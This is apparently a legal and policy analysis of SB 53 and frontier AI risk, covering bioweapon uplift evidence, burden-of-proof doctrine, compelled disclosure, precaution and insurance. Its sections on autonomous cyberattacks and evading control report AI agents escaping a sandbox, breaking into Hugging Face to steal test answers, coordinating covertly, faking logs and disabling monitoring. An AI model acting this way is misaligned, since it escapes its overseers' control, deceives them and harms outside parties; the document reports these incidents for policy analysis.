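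The trial could understate the current risk. The models it tested are now more than a year old, and a later model that suggested the right DNA sequences could remove one of the main obstacles. The participants were novices working alone. A well-funded group could hire a trained biologist, who might get much more help from the same model. SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" without specifying who receives it, so help for experienced scientists counts too.

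In other ways, the participants' work was easier than an attacker's would be. They had a free laboratory, a stock of materials and unlimited attempts, and they did not have to hide. They also did not have to obtain a dangerous virus, produce it in quantity or release it.

Developers have been less reassured by their own tests. Several adopted extra safeguards in 2025, and in April 2026 Anthropic had doubts about whether a model passed even its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. This is good evidence that developers can no longer easily show that their models are safe, but much weaker evidence that a model would make the difference between a failed attack and a successful one.

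The trial is unusually useful for judging marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools, because the comparison group had the internet. It found at most a modest benefit, but even that might matter if an attack could kill enough people. If an attempt to kill 100,000 people had a 1-in-10,000 chance of success without AI, making success 1.4 times as likely would add four expected deaths per attempt. Nobody knows the real starting probability or how many people would try, so a calculation like this cannot establish whether the risk is "material".

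The trial covered only biology, so it provides no evidence about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The incidents that Gomez and colleagues studied include an alleged plot to use ricin, but this does not show that a model materially contributed to a weapon, let alone one that could have injured more than 50 people.

### Cyberattacks without human oversight

The evidence on cyberattacks is much stronger, partly because researchers can safely let a model attack a simulated network. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed one such attack in April 2026. Anterola and colleagues consider a 32-step simulation of a corporate network the best public measure of this ability, but they caution that it does not directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed. The simulation also gives every model the same way into the network, so it does not test whether a model could find its own way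 in.

A fairly small improvement in reliability can make long attacks much more likely to succeed. If a model completes each of 32 steps 90% of the time and cannot retry, it will finish the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it will finish about 52% of the time. Legislators who wait to act until models regularly complete such attacks may therefore get little warning.

Some developers now consider their own models highly dangerous. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. Fortune (2026), reporting on this, said Astra had already reached that level and that OpenAI had paused some internal work on the model until security was stronger. OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September.

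A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI makes this judgement itself, and a company may err on the side of caution or may not mind a rating that makes its product look capable. The definition also contains no estimate of casualties or damage, so a Critical rating does not show that a model could cause $1 billion in losses.

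The best evidence that this behaviour has occurred is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the attack began. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, including one it had not released, could hack. It had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks and confined the models to a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Apparently without being told to, the models exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

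About 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the state's complaint in a later lawsuit, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

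The attack matches much of SB 53's second route. It was a cyberattack that no person seems to have directed or approved, and the models clearly contributed to the damage because they carried out the attack themselves. But the damage was far below the statutory threshold. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and did not affect other customers' models, data or software. Arnold and Llerena describe "limited monetary harm and no physical injury".

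The marginal risk is harder to judge. Human hackers also exploit unknown flaws and steal passwords, so the incident did not introduce a new kind of crime. The agents may add more risk because they act quickly and in large numbers. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, and a criminal group would struggle to coordinate 700 skilled people over a weekend.

The incident is weaker evidence about the models that customers use, because OpenAI had removed the models' safety filters and set them a hacking test. This matters less under SB 53, which also covers risks from a developer's own use of its models. Arnold and Llerena noted in July that other details were still missing, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether the instructions put strong pressure on the models to succeed. If the sandbox was badly built, the incident may be better evidence of weak security at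 OpenAI than of the models' skill.

Ordinary cybercrime is also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, according to figures that Anterola and colleagues cite. The average loss was about $19,000 per complaint, so an incident costing $1 billion would be about 52,000 times larger. A model could make online fraud much more common without causing a single incident of that size.

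Harm on that scale is more likely if an attack hits something many organisations rely on, such as a power grid or widely used software. Hugging Face is one such platform, and tampering with a popular model there could have affected many companies at once. The attack is therefore more worrying than its small cost suggests, although the agents were apparently looking only for test answers.

### Models that evade control

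The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also evaded OpenAI's control, so the same incident is evidence for SB 53's third route. It was one of several that year:

- In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. It did, then went further than the challenge required by finding a way to reach the wider internet, KQED reports.
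- In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, according to a Reuters report cited by Mission Local.
- In June, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, according to the state's allegations in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.
- In July, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.
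- Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes this as an escape from testing environments, though Anthropic said the tests had been set up incorrectly.

Meta has since disclosed unauthorised access by its own models. Of these cases, the Mythos test mainly shows capability, because the researcher had asked the model to escape. Anthropic's three breaches may be weaker evidence of evading control than the Hugging Face attack, since a badly configured test may leave a model with access it was never supposed to have. The Hugging Face agents had to defeat a barrier that OpenAI had deliberately set up.

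The total number of incidents is probably larger than the public record shows. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 of these cases. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the state's claims. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the attack.

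Calculating a failure rate from the 80 tests in which OpenAI lost control requires knowing how many tests it ran in total. The rate would be 1% if it ran 8,000 and one in a million if it ran 80 million. Even a low rate could produce frequent incidents if companies run enough agents.

The count also shows little about how often a loss of control would become a catastrophe. If all 80 incidents were independent and equally dangerous, the absence of a catastrophe would establish with 95% confidence only that the chance per incident is below about 3.7%. The real chance is probably far lower, because many of the incidents may have been trivial, but the absence of a catastrophe cannot show how much lower.

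Some agents also hid what they were doing. According to Mission Local, an independent report by METR found that the Hugging Face agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press account of the complaint. A developer that relies on logs and alerts to detect a runaway agent may get no warning if the agent can tamper with them.

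The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had significant gaps. It covered 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during that period, but weaker evidence of whether OpenAI could contain a more dangerous agent.

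None of these incidents shows that an AI model has tried to cause mass harm. In the best-documented case, the agents were trying to get a better test result. A model does not need a hostile goal to be dangerous. An agent that disabled a hospital's computers while looking for test answers could kill patients, but nobody has observed such a case.

### Whether any incident has met the law's thresholds

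None of the incidents described above is known to have killed or seriously injured anyone, or to have caused close to $1 billion in damage. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the attack on the German website.

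Because the attack hurt nobody and did little damage, the only reporting trigger that could apply was the one for a model that deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena explain that the model must use deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk. They thought the attack might meet some of these requirements but doubted that it met all.

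The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill. KQED therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. Arnold and Llerena consider this part of the trigger arguably met.

The state could also now make a stronger case that the agents deceived OpenAI than it could in July, when they noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's finding that the agents had faked logs came out in late August, more than two weeks after Snow told the hearing that the attack was not reportable.

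The state would still have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased, and the law does not specify a baseline for the increase. The state could compare the models with earlier ones that had never attacked an outside company. OpenAI could reply that the attack revealed how capable the models already were, and that stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties. Both arguments are plausible, and no court has considered either.

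Outsiders cannot easily check whether developers have reported other incidents, because the California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. The lack of public reports is so far poor evidence that nothing reportable has happened. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

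The Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI does not depend on SB 53's thresholds. The Attorney General accuses the company of misleading the public and creating a *public nuisance*, meaning a condition that interferes with the rights of a whole community. The state is asking for court orders, the company's profits from the alleged violations and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. If the case continues, OpenAI may have to produce records of incidents it has not disclosed, which could fill some gaps in the evidence.

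OpenAI has itself asked California to expand SB 53. In August, according to Engadget, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That threshold would be much lower than mass casualties, and the Hugging Face attack would probably meet it.

### Which claims that the risks were hypothetical still hold

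In August 2024, eight California members of Congress told Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Industry groups compared the bill to science fiction. Those descriptions are out of date for autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control. AI agents have escaped from a sandbox, coordinated with one another and broken into another company without instructions to do so. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Scott Singer and others, said that previously hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns".

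In May 2025, California committee staff judged catastrophic risks "speculative and remote". The claim that frontier models can harm outsiders is no longer speculative, now that Hugging Face has been a victim. It remains uncertain whether harm on the statutory scale is remote.

Critics had a stronger case when they called chemical and biological risks speculative. Developers' concerns have grown, and the laboratory trial could not rule out a substantial effect, but no public evidence establishes that a model has materially helped anyone make a chemical or biological weapon. No AI model is yet known to have caused a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it.

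Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He is right that critics were too quick to dismiss the idea that AI models could act dangerously by themselves. But SB 1047 targeted mass casualties and comparable disasters, and the incidents of 2026 did not test his warnings about harm of that size.

Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret their opposition. Khanna said that federal regulation would be better. He blamed the OpenAI incident on *reinforcement learning*, a training method that rewards a model for successful results, and called for a new institute to oversee the method. His objection is now about which government should act, so more incidents of the same kind would not necessarily change his mind.

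## Who should carry the burden when evidence is incomplete

Nobody can yet say how likely a frontier model is to cause a catastrophe, so the side that bears the burden of proof will usually lose. US law deals with other unproven harms, such as those from low doses of a poison or the side effects of new drugs, and places the burden differently in each setting. None of these rules stops a state legislature from acting before a disaster, although the free speech cases limit what it can make companies say.

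### Benzene: the regulator had to show a significant risk

In 1978 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses, but its effects at 10 parts per million were uncertain. OSHA argued that because nobody had found a safe level, industry had to prove that one existed.

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on workplace benzene exposure. No opinion had a majority, but Justice John Paul Stevens's lead opinion put the burden on OSHA to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk.

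This burden was lighter than it sounds. Stevens wrote that OSHA did not need scientific certainty, an exact probability or a count of deaths, and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. He called a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water plainly insignificant, but said a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes.

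An industry witness had estimated that benzene at existing levels would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. That is 1 in 90,000 per worker each year, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which falls between Stevens's two examples. OSHA rejected the estimate without making its own. It set the limit at 1 part per million in 1987, after it had quantified the risk. The burden of proof therefore delayed the stricter limit by nine years.

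The case interpreted a federal statute, so it does not bind state legislatures. Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes made industry prove that a substance was safe. Justice William Rehnquist went further, arguing that Congress itself should have decided whether to accept possible deaths to save money. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits in setting a limit on cotton dust, because Congress had already done so in the statute.

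SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because California's legislature imposed the main duties itself. The Benzene case would matter more if a state gave an agency open-ended power to set safety standards, as Newsom's panel has proposed. A state court could then require the agency to show a significant risk before using that power, unless the legislature had clearly placed the burden elsewhere.

Stevens also said that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below the legal limit, to check whether the limit was right. In 1985, OSHA found too little evidence of significant risk to lower dust limits in cottonseed mills. According to a Justice Department brief, medical experts unanimously recommended health checks for the workers, partly to gather the evidence needed to measure the risk. In 1987, a federal appeals court upheld OSHA's requirement for such checks. This is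 a close precedent for requiring AI developers to report on risks that would not yet justify a ban.

### Drug approval: the maker has to prove its case

Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Congress required proof of safety in 1938 and added proof of effectiveness in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. If the trials are inconclusive, the drug normally stays off the market.

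Drug approval shows that a legislature can make a company prove its product safe before selling it, but not that this would work for frontier AI. Researchers can test a drug for its stated use by comparing patients who take it with patients who do not, whereas a frontier model has many uses, and there is no accepted test for how much it would help someone make a biological weapon. Until there is one, a rule requiring proof of safety could amount to a ban. For example, the laboratory trial of 153 novices could not rule out a substantial effect, so the models it tested would not have met such a rule.

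A drug-style burden of proof also harms people. When the FDA delays a good drug, some patients die who would have lived. Delaying a useful AI model could do similar harm, which is harder to see than an accident because nobody can identify the people the model would have saved.

### Disclosure: the state has to show more than a hypothetical harm

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak, so a state may have to justify a law that makes companies publish something. The courts have come closest to a rule against speculative harms in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required unlicensed pregnancy centres to state on their premises and in their advertisements that they were not licensed medical facilities. The Court said that a required disclosure must address a harm that is "potentially real not purely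 hypothetical" and must be no broader than reasonably necessary. California had the burden of proving both.

The state failed because it had no evidence that women were mistaking the centres for medical clinics. Its rule was also heavy-handed, since it would have required a billboard with the two words "Choose Life" to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

A harm can be "potentially real" before it has happened. California could now defend SB 53 by citing the agents that broke into Hugging Face and developers' own warnings about biological weapons, a stronger case than it would have had in 2024. The *NIFLA* opinion also left in place long-accepted health and safety warnings and purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

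Safety frameworks may not qualify as purely factual. NetChoice's *Testimony In Opposition to Tennessee SB 2171* (2026) argues that a company describing its thresholds for catastrophic risk is expressing "corporate policy and judgment". This argument is serious because whether a model's risks are acceptable is a matter of opinion, unlike its release date. California avoided the billboard problem by letting companies choose their own words, but this made them give more of their own opinions.

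Both sides can cite *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The case concerned a state law that required online businesses to report, before launching a product, whether it might expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk. The judges found that companies could not do this without giving opinions on what content was harmful, so they applied strict scrutiny and held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. Keeping the reports confidential did not change the result, because the First Amendment can apply even when a company speaks only to the government.

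But the judges added that making businesses measure and report other types of risk "might not create a problem". They objected to reports about children seeing speech that the state disfavoured. A report on whether an agent could escape its developer's control is quite different from those. A report on whether a model could help with weapons is more similar, since the developer may have to judge which of the model's answers are dangerous. California would reply that its concern is mass deaths, not the ideas in the answers.

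Both rulings came early in the cases, when the judges had to decide only who was likely to win. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit let California enforce much of the rest of the children's law in March 2026, but the reporting requirement stayed blocked. The same month, the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Chiles v. Salazar* that a law regulating the content of speech cannot escape close review just because it mostly regulates conduct. California therefore could not defend SB 53's disclosure rules merely by calling them part of a safety law.

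Under these cases, a disclosure rule may face a harder constitutional test than a ban on releasing dangerous models, even though it costs companies much less, because courts generally review ordinary product safety rules more leniently than compelled speech. A developer could argue that a ban also restricts speech, since models produce text. If a court blocked only SB 53's risk assessments, the duty to report incidents might survive, because those reports are mostly factual.

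### Lawsuits: a private plaintiff needs an injury

To sue in federal court, a person needs an injury that is "concrete, particularized, and actual or imminent", as the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *First Choice v. Davenport* (2026). A company's dangerous conduct is not enough by itself. Someone whose files an AI agent has destroyed can meet this test, but someone who fears that a future model will cause a pandemic probably cannot, because the danger is uncertain and everyone shares it.

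*Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an article reposted by todayheadline, describes a Hawaii resident's 2025 request that a federal court keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could demonstrate proper safety measures. This would have given OpenAI a burden of proof like a drug maker's without any statute requiring it. OpenAI replied that AI regulation was a question for Congress and the president.

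On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, brought a much larger case in a California state court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. They want the court to ban the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The groups say the threat from AI injured them by forcing them to divert resources from other work (AP, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

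That claim has a better chance in a California court than in a federal one. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that a group cannot gain the right to sue by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. California's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, but the state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation's diverted staff time could count as such a loss. Even if the groups can sue, they must still prove that the companies broke the law and that a freeze is the right remedy.

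These rules limit private plaintiffs, not legislatures. If anything, the injury requirement strengthens the case for legislation, because people who might die in a future catastrophe can rarely sue to prevent it.

### Precaution and permissionless innovation

The law allows several answers, and many legislators choose among them by drawing on one of two general principles, often without naming it.

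The *precautionary principle* holds that governments should act against a serious threat before they have proof. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that broad versions of the principle forbid everything, because precautions create risks too. For example, a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which causes deaths through air pollution.

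In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein defended a narrower version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes. He argued that officials should take a very large harm seriously even if it is unlikely, because people tend to ignore small probabilities. Because disasters cause further damage as their effects spread, officials may also spend somewhat more than the expected loss on precautions, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, it can be reasonable to choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome. Sunstein still wanted officials to count the costs of precaution and look for the cheapest effective measure.

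Opponents can object that regulating AI also has a worst case. An engineered pandemic would be a catastrophe, but so might a pandemic that a delayed AI model could have helped to cure, or a war lost to a country with better AI. Choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome then gives no clear answer. Supporters can reply that legislators choose between particular rules, and that requiring developers to publish a safety framework is unlikely to prevent a cure. This reply supports disclosure rules, but it is a much weaker defense of the freeze that Public Citizen wants.

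*Permissionless innovation* starts from the opposite default. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should generally be free to try new technologies unless opponents make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Thierer thought that societies learn mainly by trial and error, and that a government preoccupied with worst-case scenarios would prevent the best outcomes. He preferred to address problems as they arose, through lawsuits, education and changes in industry practice.

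The main objection is that trial and error works only if society can survive the errors. Thierer replied that some precaution might be justified against a threat of tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm. His followers can add that the prospect of a lawsuit makes companies careful in advance.

Thierer and Sunstein would both allow some precaution against catastrophe, and they differ mainly over how much evidence it requires. Thierer looks for an immediate threat. Sunstein would let officials act on a threat that is remote or impossible to quantify, if it is bad enough and the precaution is cheap enough. SB 53's definition is closer to Sunstein's view because it does not require the harm to be imminent. Anthropic's draft federal bill does require imminence, which puts it closer to Thierer's.

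### How likely a disaster has to be for a duty to pay

Simple arithmetic can make this disagreement more precise. A duty pays for itself when:

yearly chance of disaster × share of that chance the duty removes × loss > yearly cost of the duty

Suppose a disclosure law costs the companies it covers a total of $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by a tenth. The law breaks even if that chance was 5% without it, because a tenth of 5% of $1 billion is $5 million. If the chance was 1%, the law saves an average of $1 million a year but costs $5 million.

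The table shows how the break-even chance changes with the loss and the cost. In the last row, a ban on releasing a model removes 90% of the risk but costs $2 billion a year, mostly in lost benefits to users. All the figures are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation.

| Duty | $1 billion loss | $10 billion loss | $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure costing $5 million, removing 10% of the risk | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
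| Disclosure costing $50 million, removing 10% of the risk | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Ban on release costing $2 billion, removing 90% of the risk | Never pays | 22% | 2.2% |

For a $1 billion loss, SB 53's threshold, even the cheaper disclosure law would pay for itself only if the chance of disaster were at least 5% a year. An industry critic could reasonably doubt that the chance is that high. For a $100 billion loss, a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 would be enough.

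The ban removes nine times as much risk as disclosure but costs 400 times as much as the cheaper disclosure law, so the chance of disaster must be about 44 times as high for the ban to break even, whatever the size of the loss. Evidence too weak to justify a ban can therefore still justify disclosure. A state that already had the disclosure law should count only what the ban would add. The ban would cost another $1.995 billion and remove a further 80% of the original risk, so for a $100 billion loss it would break even at a yearly chance of disaster of about 2.5%.

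The 10% risk reduction assumed for disclosure is the least supported number, because nobody has measured how much risk a published framework removes. An empty framework may remove none. If the reduction were 1%, the break-even chance for a $1 billion loss would rise from 5% to 50%. Low cost alone therefore can't justify a light duty, and its supporters also need some reason to think that it changes what companies do.

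### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts only the disasters that a duty prevents directly, but disclosure can also help by informing officials. Suppose there is a 1-in-20 chance each year that a report reveals a flaw, and that fixing it saves $200 million on average. That information is worth $10 million a year, twice the cost of the cheaper disclosure law, even if the law prevents nothing else. The state gets this benefit only if it has staff who can understand the reports and someone acts on them. Good evidence could also show that a danger is slight and let legislators repeal a useless rule.

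Compliance budgets leave out the benefits users lose when a release is delayed. If paperwork delayed a model worth $1.2 billion a year to its users by two weeks, they would lose about $46 million. Adding this to the $5 million would raise the break-even chance for a $1 billion loss to about 51%. SB 53 sets no waiting period before release, so it should cause little delay unless companies finish their reports late. Rules that require outside approval could cause much longer delays.

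The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows the chance of disaster. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to AP, but legislators cannot use that figure in the formula because it is not a yearly chance and is not tied to a particular size or type of harm.

The calculation is still useful when experts disagree. Suppose one credible expert puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster at 2% and another puts it at 0.002%. A legislator who trusts them equally should use the average, about 1%, which is above the 0.5% needed to justify cheap disclosure. Almost all of that average comes from the higher estimate, so an opponent can fairly object that this method rewards whoever offers the most frightening number. Legislators should therefore ask what evidence supports each estimate before averaging them.

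The formula doesn't work well for human extinction. US agencies often value preventing one death at about $13 million. Eight billion deaths would therefore be valued at roughly $100 quadrillion, and the $5 million duty would break even at a yearly chance of about 1 in 2 billion. No evidence could distinguish a chance that small from zero, so the formula has the same weakness as the argument from irreversible harm. It is more useful for disasters whose size and causes people can describe in some detail.

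### What insurers' reluctance shows

Both sides might look to insurers for an answer, since insurers estimate the chance of losses. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The lawsuit against the five AI companies cites a statement Anthropic filed with federal securities regulators on 10 November 2026. According to Athrappully's summary, Anthropic said the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses from a catastrophic AI incident.

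Insurers' refusals to cover AI risks and companies' warnings to investors do not show that a catastrophe is likely. Suppose an insurer has $20 billion and a client could cause a $100 billion loss. If the yearly chance of that loss were 1%, a $1 billion premium would cover the average yearly loss. If it were 0.01%, a $10 million premium would. The insurer could not pay the claim in either case, so its refusal is consistent with both probabilities. Companies also have a legal reason to warn investors about remote dangers, since shareholders may sue if a company fails to mention a risk.

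Insurers have other reasons to hesitate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer can cover 10,000 houses against fire because they rarely all burn at the same time. AI also changes so quickly that records of past losses soon become a poor guide to future ones.

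Existing insurance coverage does not show that the risks are small either. Many ordinary policies may pay for harm by AI agents only because they do not mention it, which insurers call *silent coverage*. Insurers have not priced most of this risk, and some have begun to exclude it. Trout and colleagues think that policies covering billions of dollars in losses from AI agents could be available by 2030. In their view, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control would need special arrangements, such as a fund shared by developers or a government guarantee.

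The lack of insurance does weaken the claim that lawsuits will make developers careful enough. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion in damage can pay at most a tenth of it. If the yearly chance of such a disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $5 billion a year for society but at most $500 million for the company, so the company may decline to spend $1 billion on a precaution that would save society several times as much.

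Trout proposes that governments require the few leading developers to carry insurance for catastrophic risks, preferably from a specialised insurer that they own jointly. Each developer would have to convince an insurer that its precautions were good enough, and the premiums would give legislators a risk estimate from an insurer that loses money if the estimate is too low. But insurance can make companies less careful, because someone else pays for the damage, so the plan depends on the insurer checking its clients closely. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he states that it did not fund the research.

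The plan could place a heavier burden on developers than it appears to. If a state required insurance that no company would sell, it would in effect ban the release of even safe models. The government could avoid this by guaranteeing to cover the largest losses, as the United States has done for nuclear power since 1957, but taxpayers would then bear part of the risk.
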